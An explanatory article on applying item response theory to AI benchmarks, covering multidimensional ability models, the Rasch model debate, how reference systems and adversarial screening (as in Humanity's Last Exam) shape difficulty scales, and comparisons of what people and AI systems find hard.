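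A ranking can change a lot depending on which effects are counted. When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of the correct answer from the scores, Phi fell from 396th to 814th and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th. They chose this pair as an illustration, but half of all systems moved by 61 places or fewer. The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. In the scoring experiment, a similar adjustment to the label-based results lowered their correlation with the ranking based on full answers from 0.98 to 0.88 among 17 systems.

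### Reasoning and safety

The Phi and DeepSeek results come from a single benchmark. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, applies a multidimensional model to 16 benchmarks, with over 34,000 questions and 100 open-weight systems. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning and ten test safety, but Ai2 did not give the statistical model this grouping. The analysis still produced two main dimensions that matched the two groups fairly well, and it produced the same two each time the researchers repeated it from scratch.

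The next table shows how strongly systems' scores on five of the benchmarks correlate with their estimated abilities on each dimension. The values are absolute, so they don't show whether a correlation is positive or negative.

| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
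| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Lacking dangerous knowledge | 0.89 | 0.21 |

BBQ is grouped with the safety benchmarks, but its scores correlate with general reasoning. One of its questions concerns a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber. A system can fail it because of prejudice about age or because it loses track of who did what. WMDP scores correlate negatively with reasoning, because the benchmark rewards systems for not supplying knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. Its items are therefore harder for systems that reason better, and no single ability could explain performance on a test that combined them with MMLU-Pro.

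Items within a benchmark can differ too. HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted song lyrics, and Ai2 found that these were much less closely related to safety than requests for a phishing email.

BenchMIRT correctly predicted whether a system would solve a question 79% of the time, on pairs of system and question it had not seen. A simpler method, which assumed that a system does about as well on each question as on the benchmark as a whole, was right 70% of the time. The difference in accuracy does not show how much the second dimension helps, because the simpler method also ignores differences in difficulty, which the Rasch model would capture. A plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at predicting how systems would rank on unseen questions. The dimensions depend on the choice of benchmarks, and all 100 systems date from March 2025 or earlier.

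A single ability estimate can hide a decline in one skill. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) gives the example of Amber-6.7B, whose score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, fell during training. When the researchers fitted one ability across all benchmarks, the system's estimated ability rose. The fitted model gave more weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a forum post, splits a well-known single-number index of AI capability into four skills.

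Within one benchmark, the case for several abilities is weaker. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* reports that statistical models with two to five abilities per benchmark did not consistently fit better than models with one. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports that repeated runs of a two-ability model gave difficulty estimates that varied too much to be stable on 13 of the 14 smaller benchmarks it covers.

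### Changing the items or changing the model

A tester whose items do not fit the Rasch model can remove or rewrite the items, or choose a different model. Testers have disagreed for decades about which to do. *Hambleton's 9 Theses*, a summary of Hambleton's side of a 1992 debate, says that Frederic Lord had rejected Rasch's model before Rasch's work became widely known in 1960, because it fitted Lord's data less well. Lord's own model included discrimination. In the late 1950s, Allan Birnbaum gave Lord's model the form used above and added guessing.

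Hambleton's opponent in the debate was Benjamin Wright, Rasch's leading American advocate. Wright (1992), in *IRT in the 1990s*, argues that items are like the marks on a ruler, and that "the ruler has to be the same for every child measured". His example is a word recognition test whose words, from easiest to hardest, are "red", "away", "drink" and "octopus". If the items' curves cross, this order might hold for a first-grader, while "red" becomes harder than "drink" for a third-grader. Wright asks what such a test could be measuring.

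Linacre and Fisher argue in *Harvey Goldstein's Objections to Rasch Measurement* that the easy items show what it means to have little of an ability, and the hard ones show what it means to have a lot. If the items' order of difficulty changes with ability, we can no longer say that division is harder than addition without adding "for people at this level".

Andrich learned from working with Rasch that the case for the model rests on what measurement requires, not on how well it describes a particular set of answers. Proponents of the Rasch model therefore treat a poor fit as a reason to examine the data. Rasch found the harmful time limits in the Danish military tests this way. A more flexible model might have absorbed some of the effect into the items' discrimination parameters and left the problem undiscovered.

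Hambleton replies that scientists develop models to explain data, not the reverse. Discarding items because they do not fit changes what the test covers, and may remove some of the best ones, since items with high discrimination are good at separating more able people from less able ones. In *Consequences of Using the Rasch Model for Educational Assessment* (Goldstein, 1979), Goldstein objects that the tester ends up defining attainment by whichever items fit, although the more interesting items may be those whose difficulty varies between children. He adds that even random events can fit the Rasch model very well, so a good fit does not show that the items measure anything. Stanford AIMS Lab similarly warns that by deleting enough items from an AI benchmark, a tester can almost always make the rest fit a single scale, even if the data are noise.

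Wright's side argues in *More Objections to the Rasch Model* that items need only fit the model well enough to be useful, and that those with extremely high or low discrimination usually have other defects. The quality of the checks for fit therefore matters. Goldstein and Blinkhorn cite a comparison in which a commonly used check rejected 16% of items on average and a more sensitive one rejected 69%.

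They also point out that a test of two abilities can appear to fit a model with only one. Linacre and Fisher accept this, and recommend looking for patterns in the answers that the Rasch model fails to predict. Whether to split the test then depends on its purpose. A teacher who wants to know what a pupil is struggling with may need separate scores for arithmetic and algebra, while a school deciding whether to move the pupil up a grade may not.

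Goldstein (2015), in *Rasch measurement*, calls the requirement of a common order of difficulty "extremely restrictive" and sees no convincing theoretical reason for it. Linacre and Fisher's example of division and addition is a reasonable answer, since a common order does make results easier to interpret. But the example doesn't show that a given set of items has such an order.

The flexible models can be hard to estimate reliably. Wright complains that their estimates of ability and discrimination depend on each other and can drift further and further from the truth. Hambleton answers that good software prevents this when tests are moderately long and samples are large, but he accepts that the Rasch model is useful when it fits well and samples are modest. AI benchmark results often cover too few systems to count as a large sample. In the MMLU-Pro table, each item's discrimination would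 have to be estimated from the answers of 48 systems, many of which are probably closely related.

When testing AI systems, whether to remove items that don't fit the Rasch model depends on what the tester wants to claim. To say that one system leads another by one logit on any item in a domain, the tester needs items that fit the model at least approximately. To predict which tasks a system will fail, it makes more sense to keep the misfitting items and model how their difficulty differs between systems. Removing adjective order and geometric shapes from BBH would make the results for Phi and DeepSeek fit the Rasch model better, but it would also remove the results that matter most to someone who needs either skill.

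## How does the choice of reference systems change the difficulty of a test?

Even when a set of items fits the Rasch model, its difficulty values are estimated from the answers of a particular group of systems. This reference group sets the scale's zero, so using a different group shifts every item's difficulty by the same amount without changing any prediction. The estimates are also inaccurate if the group is too small or its systems are too similar. If designers use the group to decide which items to keep, the choice of group also affects which items end up in the test.

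### Moving the zero

Suppose systems P, Q and R have abilities of −1, 0 and 1, and the tester sets the average ability to zero. An item of difficulty 1.5 lies above all three, and their average probability of solving it is 21%. The tester then adds two stronger systems, S and T, with abilities of 3 and 4 on the same scale. The average ability is now 1.4, so setting it back to zero lowers every ability and difficulty by 1.4.

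| | First calibration | After adding S and T |
|---|---|---|
| P | −1 | −2.4 |
| Q | 0 | −1.4 |
| R | 1 | −0.4 |
| S | | 1.6 |
| T | | 2.6 |
| The item | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Average share of systems solving the item | 21% | 48% |
| R's chance of solving the item | 38% | 38% |

The item has gone from hard to average, and R has gone from the best system to a below-average one. But R is still half a logit below the item and solves it as often as before. If the two added systems had been weak, at −3 and −4, the item's difficulty would have risen to 2.9, with 13% of systems solving it.

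Models with a discrimination parameter also leave the unit open. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, write out the algebra for the two-parameter model. We can subtract any number *m* from all abilities and difficulties and divide the results by any positive number *s*, as long as we multiply the discriminations by *s*:

(*s* × discrimination) × [(ability − *m*) / *s* − (difficulty − *m*) / *s*] = discrimination × (ability − difficulty)

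Testers often choose *s* so that the standard deviation of the abilities is 1. The gap between Q and R is then 1.2 units in the group of three but 0.5 units in the group of five, because the larger group's abilities are more spread out. A lead of one standard deviation on one leaderboard may therefore be much larger or smaller than a lead of one standard deviation on another.

*Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016) gives an early example of a difficulty scale whose zero depends on the reference group. It calibrated language items on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Most of the difficulties were negative, which means that the average worker had at least a 50% chance of solving most of the items. The items may still have been hard for the language software of the time.

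A tester can prevent these shifts by setting the zero at the difficulty of one item, as Rasch did, or at the ability of one system. If two sets of values already exist, the tester needs items or systems that appear in both to work out the shift between them.

### Few systems, many of them related

Re-centring does no harm as long as the differences between items are right, but a reference group may not contain enough information to estimate those differences. In the extreme case, no system solves an item. Suppose ten systems of ability 0 all fail it. If its difficulty were 2, the chance of ten failures would be 28%. At a difficulty of 4 the chance is 83%, at 6 it is 98%, and at 8 it is 99.7%. A higher difficulty always fits the data better, so there is no best finite estimate. The same is true of an item that every system solves, except that a lower difficulty always fits better. Adding one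 stronger system that solves the unsolved item would give it a finite difficulty estimate, though a very uncertain one.

Many tools avoid infinite values with a prior, an assumption about which difficulties are plausible before anyone looks at the answers. The result depends heavily on that assumption. For the same ten failures, the most plausible difficulty for the unsolved item is 2.6 if the prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and 3.7 if the standard deviation is 4.

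Even when some reference systems pass an item and others fail it, estimating its difficulty precisely requires systems whose abilities are close to that difficulty. The next table gives the approximate standard error of an item's estimated difficulty in logits, assuming the systems' abilities are known and equal.

| Number of systems | Item at the systems' level | Item 3 logits above the systems |
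|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

We learn little about exactly how hard an item is from a system that almost always fails it. Placing the distant item as precisely as the near one therefore takes about five and a half times as many systems. The MMLU-Pro table has 48 systems, so the standard error of an item's difficulty would be about 0.3 logits even if the item were exactly at their level. Two such items would have to differ by about 0.8 logits before a tester could be confident which was harder.

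These figures assume that the systems are independent, but many AI systems share a base model or training data. If a leaderboard's 100 systems are ten groups of ten near-copies that give the same answers, the effective sample is ten, and the standard error for an item at their level rises from 0.2 to about 0.6. Takayama and Shimizu warn that their own standard errors assume independence, which related systems can violate. They add that repeated queries to one system do not create new test-takers. A hundred attempts can show precisely how often that system solves an item, but not whether other systems of the same ability would do as well.

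Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, examined how much these problems matter in practice. On AI benchmarks, the systems' abilities may also be skewed, or fall into clusters with gaps between them. The researchers took realistic item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and generated artificial tables of answers under three item response models. Because they had set the true values themselves, they could check how well a tool recovered them. They compared four tools under 18,000 simulated conditions:

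- Marginal maximum likelihood averages over an assumed distribution of abilities to find the best item parameters.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws a long series of plausible values for all the parameters.
- Variational inference replaces that slow sampling with a simpler approximation.
- The neural pseudo-Siamese estimator trains a pair of neural networks, one for systems and one for items.

The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods built for large tables could still run, but they returned unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few systems or when the systems' abilities did not follow a bell curve. *Lost in Benchmarks?*, which introduced the neural estimator, also notes that the abilities of AI systems do not always follow one. A benchmark with thousands of items and a few dozen systems can therefore be too large for the classical methods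 while having too few systems for the newer methods to be reliable. Rasch's method of conditioning on total scores avoids the bell-curve assumption, but it can't make up for a lack of independent systems.

Takayama and Shimizu try to get more information from each system by using the probability it assigns to the correct option on a multiple-choice item, which some systems reveal. A probability of 0.9 is more informative than a score of 1 for a right answer. In simulations, adding systems that report these probabilities improved the item estimates more efficiently than adding systems with only right or wrong answers. The simulations assume that both kinds of answer reflect the same underlying chance of success and that the probabilities are less noisy. Real data may not meet these conditions. When the researchers combined MMLU results from two leaderboards, they found systematic shifts in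 ability between the two testing procedures. Probabilities are also unavailable for many commercial systems and for some systems that reason at length before they answer.

When two calibrations of the same items disagree, the pattern of disagreement helps to identify the cause. If the Rasch model holds and only the zero has moved, every item shifts by the same amount. Estimation error scatters the items around that shift by about as much as their standard errors predict. Larger deviations from the shift suggest that some items are harder for one group than for the other, relative to the rest of the test. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) lists dependence on the tested population as one of the limits of item response theory, and instead uses a written rubric to rate what each item demands.

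### Keeping only the items that a system fails

Benchmark designers who want a hard test often try candidate items on a leading system and keep the ones it fails. If this reference system solves 400 of 1,000 candidates and the designers keep the other 600, the system scores 0% on the finished test by construction. Its score on a second attempt depends on why it failed those items the first time.

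If all the items are equally hard and the system has a 40% chance on each, it failed the remaining items by chance. On a second attempt, it would score about 40% on them, as would any other system of the same ability. Removing the 400 items it solved therefore doesn't make the test any harder.

Suppose instead that the failures come from fixed gaps in knowledge, so that the system always solves the same 400 items and never the other 600. It again scores 0% on the test. Another system that also solves 40% of the original items, but whose gaps are unrelated to the first system's, scores 40%. The first system therefore looks much less able than the second, although they are equally able on the original items.

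Real systems probably fall between these extremes. The reference system might always solve 200 items, solve another 400 half the time and never solve the remaining 400. It would still average 40%. On a typical run it would fail 600 items, and on a rerun it would solve about 100 of those.

Screening can also work as intended. Suppose half of the candidate items are easier for every system and half are harder, and the reference system has a 70% chance of success on each easier item and a 10% chance on each harder one. Of the 600 items it fails, 450 come from the harder half. The average chance of success drops from 40% on all the candidates to 25% on these 600, both for the reference system and for systems of equal ability.

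| Why the reference system failed | Its score on a rerun | Score of an equally able system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 40% | 40% |
| Many of the items are harder for every system | 25% | 25% |
| Partly chance, partly its own gaps | 17% | 40% |
| Its own gaps alone | 0% | 40% |

In the third row, the two systems appear to be 1.2 logits apart although they are equally able. A Rasch calibration on the remaining 600 items may not reveal the error, because without the 400 items the designers removed, the reference system's answers could look just like a weaker system's.

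Requiring several systems to fail each item makes the test depend less on the gaps of any one system. If five systems each failed 60% of the candidate items independently, all five would fail about 8% of them. But systems from the same period learn from much the same text and may share gaps. Items that test a shared gap are always kept. A later system without that gap would then gain much more on this test than on a random sample of the original items.

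### Humanity's Last Exam

One of the best-known benchmarks of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam, organized by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. It has 2,500 questions from over a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, and the organizers offered $500,000 in prizes. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the questions were screened before any human reviewer saw them.

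Each question with an image went to four systems: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. A question that required an exact answer passed the screen only if every system failed it. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one system answered correctly, since that system might have guessed. The organizers logged over 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then improved and selected questions in two rounds.

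The organizers afterwards tested six systems on the full set, including the four that had screened every question.

| System | Took part in the screening | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6% |
| o1 | yes | 8.0% |

The best score, 8.0%, came from o1, one of the screening systems. It counts questions that o1 missed during screening and later got right, sometimes after reviewers had revised them, plus any multiple-choice questions that o1 alone solved during screening. The score does not mean that o1 could answer only 8% of the questions experts would think of asking. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design" and that the scores above zero reflect noise in the systems' answers. They warn against treating small changes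 near zero as progress.

The table also contains evidence that the questions were hard for that generation of systems in general. If they had only probed the particular gaps of the screening systems, other systems of similar ability should have done far better, but Grok 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did not. The questions may be hard for any system, or the systems may have had gaps in common.

On the text-only questions, o3-mini, another system not used to screen the questions, scored 13.4% against 7.8% for o1. Its lead came mainly from mathematics (18.6% against 7.4%) and physics (15.3% against 6.9%), while o1 scored slightly higher in the humanities and chemistry. This pattern suggests that missing the screening doesn't fully explain o3-mini's lead, but we can't tell from the scores how much of the lead it does explain.

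By November 2026, the best systems scored much higher. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The rise from o1's 8.0% is 3.5 logits, which multiplies the odds of success by 33. This is a very large improvement on these questions, but it does not measure the difference in ability between the two systems. The organizers chose the questions because o1 failed them, and they could not have screened them against Fable 5.2, which did not yet exist. Fable 5.2 also had tools that o1 lacked.

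Fable 5.2's score of 74.2% also depends on the reference systems. The set leaves out the questions that the 2024 systems could already answer, and Fable 5.2 would probably do better on those, so the score doesn't mean that it can answer about three quarters of expert questions. If the organizers held a new round and screened the questions against Fable 5.2, the same system would score close to zero on them, unless many of its failures were due to chance.

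Uncertain answer keys also make the top of the scale hard to interpret. The organizers estimate that experts disagree with the official answer on 15.4% of the public questions and on about 18% of a sample from biology, chemistry and health, which would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question. They argue that some of the disputed answers depend on unpublished laboratory experience or on an obscure paper that a single reviewer would miss. Questions with a wrong key are more likely to pass a screen, because a system that gives the right answer is marked wrong.

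The organizers could measure how much the screening lowered the scores by testing the same systems on a random sample of the candidates from before the screening. The difference between a system's two scores would show the effect for that system.

### Are adversarial tests fair?

Researchers argued about this kind of selection well before Humanity's Last Exam. They call it adversarial, and the adversary is the system that must get an item wrong for the item to be kept. Designers can use an adversary to filter existing items, or ask people to write new ones while the adversary answers each one immediately.

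*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested filtering on four datasets, using 18 language models, small by today's standards, as adversaries. Two of the datasets test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the other two are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The filter, AFLite, converts each item into the adversary's internal representation of it. It then trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the training data, removes the items that most of them get right, and repeats this on the remaining items.

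Stronger adversaries generally left items that were harder for the other systems. On the sentence dataset MNLI, most systems scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%. On three of the datasets, though, the very weakest systems did slightly better as the adversary became stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that some items are easier for weak systems than for strong ones, so a strong adversary leaves them in.

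Changing the adversary used to filter the items changed the rankings, even among systems that weren't based on the same model as the adversary. Noise may be part of the reason, since a few items can decide the order when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%. It is harder to explain by noise why a system fell several places in almost every case, and never rose, when the filter used the same base model.

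The same bias appeared in ANLI, a dataset that people wrote to defeat particular systems. RoBERTa-Large was the adversary in the second and third rounds, and it scored well below chance on those items. A system that merely lacked the relevant ability would guess and score about 33%. To score lower, it has to choose wrong answers consistently, as we would expect if the writers had found mistakes it makes repeatedly. Phang and colleagues draw weaker conclusions here than for filtering because only two of the tested systems had served as adversaries for such datasets.

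Five people had labelled each sentence pair, and filtering with stronger adversaries also left more pairs on which they disagreed. These pairs may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Using several adversaries together might reduce the bias against any one of them, but Phang and colleagues expect that filtering would still favour such pairs.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, accept the concerns behind adversarial filtering but argue that designers should address them directly. They say a fixed test should cover the full range of relevant language skills, have consistent labels, contain enough items to detect real differences and discourage the use of harmfully biased systems. A test that keeps only the items one system fails may not cover the full range of skills. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's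 NLU?* (2023) adds that large numbers of adversarial items can give too much weight to rare events, and that item writers may concentrate on a few weaknesses of the system they are trying to fool.

Designers of adversarial tests reply that ordinary benchmarks stop being useful too quickly. *Dynabench* (2021) presents a web platform where people try, over several rounds, to write items that the best available systems get wrong. This is meant to expose the systems' shortcomings and provide data for training better ones. When the systems improve, a new round can target their remaining errors.

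This is a good reason to build such tests, but it does not answer the complaint about fairness. A developer looking for a system's weaknesses wants items that target them, even if those items are easy for another system. Someone comparing the two systems needs items chosen without using either. Phang and colleagues also do not reject adversarial tests, but they advise researchers to evaluate a wide range of systems and not to judge a test's difficulty by the score of the system it was built against. On Humanity's Last Exam, comparing two recent systems is less prone to this bias than comparing either with o1, although a system closely related to one used for screening may still be at a disadvantage.

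### One system as the zero

FrontierCS 2, a benchmark of research tasks in computer science, uses a single system to define a score of zero (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Nearly all of its 48 tasks start from a published paper and its released code. The designers delete the paper's main contribution from the code. An AI agent then has five hours to write a replacement that beats the original on every measure, such as speed, memory use and accuracy, and on test cases the agent has not seen.

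The benchmark's capability index gives the agent Kimi K2.7 a score of 0 and counts ten points per logit:

index = 10 × (ability of the agent − ability of Kimi K2.7)

A task's difficulty is the index at which an agent passes it half the time. Adding stronger agents re-centred the scale for P, Q and R, but it does not re-centre this one. If Mang and colleagues had put the zero at Claude Opus 5.5, the best agent, the other agents would have negative scores, but the gaps between agents would not change. Kimi K2.7, the anchor, attempted each task once, so its ability is estimated from 48 runs, and any error in that estimate shifts all the other scores together. The researchers include this error in the reported uncertainty ranges by re-estimating Kimi K2.7's ability each time they resample the tasks. These ranges distinguish only agents whose scores are far apart.

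Even with the zero fixed, the rest of the scale depends on which agents are tested. If every run on a task either beats both of two measures or misses both, the fit merges them into one, because there is no data to distinguish them. Adding an agent that beats only one would separate them and could change the task's estimated difficulty. The fit also uses the margin by which a run's score beats or misses the original code's score, and for many tasks that margin is measured in units of the spread of the agents' own scores.

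On 16 of the 48 tasks, every agent fails, so passes and failures alone would give these tasks no finite difficulty. The margins help to estimate how hard they are. In one of these tasks, agents have to speed up a program that generates video without lowering the image quality. Most runs are faster than the original on every clip, but none stays within all the quality limits. GPT-6 Astra comes closest and fails on only two clips. These partial results show that the task is not far beyond the agents' ability. When no run beats a part of a task, the fit relies on a prior that pulls that part's difficulty towards the task's other evidence. The prior is wide, with a standard deviation of about 40 points, and Mang and colleagues do not rank individual tasks by difficulty because the estimates are too uncertain.

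A ten-point lead also makes less difference in practice than the definition suggests, because the fit allows performance on each run to vary around the agent's ability, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. If one agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at part of a task, an agent ten points ahead has a chance of about 65%, whereas the plain Rasch formula would give 73%.

Claude Opus 5.5 passes 58% of its runs, and the median task's difficulty is about equal to the model's index. These results are relative to the human authors' code, which defines success on each task and therefore can't be used to score the authors themselves. In the video task, for example, a program has to run in at most 96% of the original's time, so the original would fail. To score people, the designers would have to ask other researchers to attempt the same tasks under the same conditions.

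## Are the questions that people find hard also hard for AI systems?

Many benchmark items are labeled by how hard they are for people, using a school grade, an expert's rating or the share of students who failed. If these labels also held for AI systems, testers could predict which items a system would fail before running it, and could place people and systems on one scale. This would require the items to have the same relative difficulty for both groups, though one group could succeed more often than the other.

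### Differential item functioning

An item shows differential item functioning if it is harder for test-takers in one group than for equally able test-takers in another. Ability has to be held equal because a more able group will solve an item more often even if the item works the same way for everyone (Wallin and Huang, *Differential Item Functioning*, 2026).

The usual check therefore compares success on the item only among test-takers with similar scores on the rest of the test. In this made-up example, 100 people and 80 AI systems take the same test.

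| Score on the rest of the test | People who solve the item | Systems that solve the item | People's odds ÷ systems' odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 of 80 (25%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 3 |
| High | 15 of 20 (75%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 3 |
| All | 35 of 100 (35%) | 28 of 80 (35%) | 1 |

At either score level, people's odds of success on the item are three times those of the systems. Overall, the item looks equally hard for both groups because most of the systems have high scores. The Mantel–Haenszel method, a standard test, combines the odds ratios from all score levels into one. Here the result is 3, so the item is ln 3, or 1.1 logits, harder for systems than for people of equal ability. Other methods can also detect a gap that changes with ability.

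Such a gap does not prove that the item is flawed. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) used the text of 42,180 school test items to train language models to predict differential item functioning (DIF) between groups of students. Many of the words associated with DIF came from minor topics that the tests deliberately cover.

### What to match on

The matching score comes from the other items, so the method works only if those items are equally hard for people of equal ability in both groups. Testers call an item an anchor if they assume it meets this condition. Wallin and Huang give an example in which that assumption is wrong. Three of five items are equally hard for both groups, and the other two are easier for the second group by 0.6 and 0.8 logits. The tester mistakenly uses item 5, one of those two, as the anchor.

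| | True advantage of the second group | Apparent advantage with item 5 as anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Items 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Item 4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Item 5 | 0.8 | 0 |

The second group now appears 0.8 logits more able than it is, and the three fair items appear biased against it. Both columns predict exactly the same answers, so no amount of data can show which is right.

A common remedy is to assume that most items are fair and set the median advantage to zero. This recovers the true values here because three of the five items are fair. But if the true advantages were 0, 0, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, the median would be 0.6, and the two fair items would again look biased. Some testers instead remove items that look biased from the matching score and repeat the analysis, which works only if the items they keep are fair. Methods that search for anchors automatically also assume that many items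 are fair, as *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) notes.

That assumption may be reasonable for two groups of students, but it is much less safe for people and AI systems, which may differ on most items. Without a trustworthy anchor, we can't say how much harder an item is for AI systems than for people of equal ability.

We can still compare pairs of items. If item A is one logit harder than item B for people but two logits easier for systems, the reversal holds wherever we put the zero, although we can't tell which item is responsible. Most studies of people and AI therefore compare the order or spacing of difficulties within each group. They usually summarize the result as a correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for no relationship and −1 for perfect reversal.

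### Arithmetic and mazes

Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave 100 small puzzles to 104 American adults and to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The puzzles came from five families, with 20 in each:

- Arithmetic: combine four numbers to make 24.
- Maze: find a shortest path from start to goal.
- Rooks: place tokens on a board so that no two share a row or column.
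- Minesweeper: pick a hidden cell that must be safe, or one that must contain a mine.
- Sudoku: find a legal cell for a given digit.

Each puzzle had three to eight correct answers, because the study's main aim was to compare which of them people and systems choose. People solved 90.5% of the puzzles and the systems at least 98%. It is hard to tell from such high success rates which puzzles are harder, so the researchers measured effort instead. For people, they used the median time taken to answer correctly. For each system, they used the median number of reasoning tokens, the pieces of text it generates while working towards an answer, over 100 attempts. They took logarithms of both.

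| Puzzle family | People and GPT-5.6 Sol | People and Claude Opus 4.8 | People and Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Maze | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Rooks | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Minesweeper | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Sudoku | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| **Average** | **0.59** | **0.72** | **0.62** |

All 15 correlations were positive, but with only 20 puzzles per family, the two lowest could easily be due to chance. Within families, the systems agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other (the average correlations between systems were 0.60 to 0.72).

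When the researchers pooled all 100 puzzles, the correlations between people and systems dropped to between −0.51 and −0.32, while those between systems ranged from 0.76 to 0.88. People took the longest on arithmetic on average, but every system used the fewest tokens on it. Mazes took the most tokens, yet people solved them faster than the average puzzle.

Four imaginary puzzles are enough to show how this reversal arises. Here 1 is the easiest and 4 the hardest.

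| Puzzle | Difficulty for people | Difficulty for systems |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic A | 3 | 1 |
| Arithmetic B | 4 | 2 |
| Maze C | 1 | 3 |
| Maze D | 2 | 4 |

People and systems agree that B is harder than A and that D is harder than C, so the correlation within each pair is 1. To get the correlation across all four puzzles, we subtract the average of 2.5 from every value and multiply the two results for each puzzle. For A, this gives 0.5 × (−1.5) = −0.75. The other three puzzles also give −0.75, so the sum is −3. The squared distances from the average add up to 5 in each column, so the correlation is −3/5 = −0.6. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

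The time people take is a reasonable guide to which of two mazes will be harder for a system, but it would mislead someone choosing between mazes and arithmetic. A test with more arithmetic would take people longer but require less effort from the systems, so a single difficulty value per puzzle could not describe both groups.

The study measures effort rather than failure, using time for people and tokens for the systems, which are not the same kind of effort. People could also try again after a wrong answer, while the systems answered once. The systems received each puzzle as an image, and they may have used some of their tokens on mazes to work out where the walls were, in which case a text version could have changed the order of the families.

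### Easy words that systems miss

Studies of word puzzles compare people's actual failures with those of AI models. In the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, players make words from seven letters, and every word must include one particular letter. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) compared AI models' results on 58 of these puzzles with those of 10,000 players per puzzle. They tested seven models in 39 configurations, which differed mainly in how much the model could write or reason.

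Words that more people missed also tended to be harder for the systems, but the correlations were only 0.28 to 0.42. Most people found some of the words that the systems missed most often.

| Word | Players who found it | Attempts by AI systems that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| loll | 83% | 98% |
| annotation | 86% | 97% |
| papa | 89% | 96% |
| data | 91% | 94% |

Thirty of the 39 configurations used small or mid-sized models from the Qwen3 family, so these averages mostly reflect weak systems. But "loll" was in three puzzles, and the systems found it in only about two of 117 attempts, so the stronger ones must have missed it nearly every time too. Tuck and Verma suggest that the systems favour letter sequences that look typical of English and so overlook words with doubled or repeated letters, but they did not test this hypothesis.

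The low correlations probably exaggerate how much people and AI systems differ in which words they find hard. A system either finds a word or misses it on a given attempt, and the randomness of that result is enough to keep the correlation well below 1. The game also offers players hints, which may have made some words easier for them.

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) report that people and AI systems can differ in which of two whole tasks they find harder. They tested 23 systems on eight tasks that economists use to make people exert effort, with 20 attempts per task. The systems added three numbers correctly every time, but correctly counted the zeros in a table of 150 digits only 27% of the time. Belotti and colleagues describe addition as the more demanding task for people, although they did not test any people. The systems also struggled to fill in a small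 Sudoku grid, which takes people some effort too, and succeeded 25% of the time.

The systems varied widely around these averages. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, counted the zeros correctly 85% of the time. The researchers limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, including reasoning, which may have hurt performance on tasks with many steps.

### Predictions and labels

Testing new exam questions on students is slow and expensive, so several researchers have asked AI systems to predict how hard students would find them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 systems the questions and correct answers from four exams, and compared the predictions with how hard real students had found the questions.

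| Exam | Items | Average correlation | Best system's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 667 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

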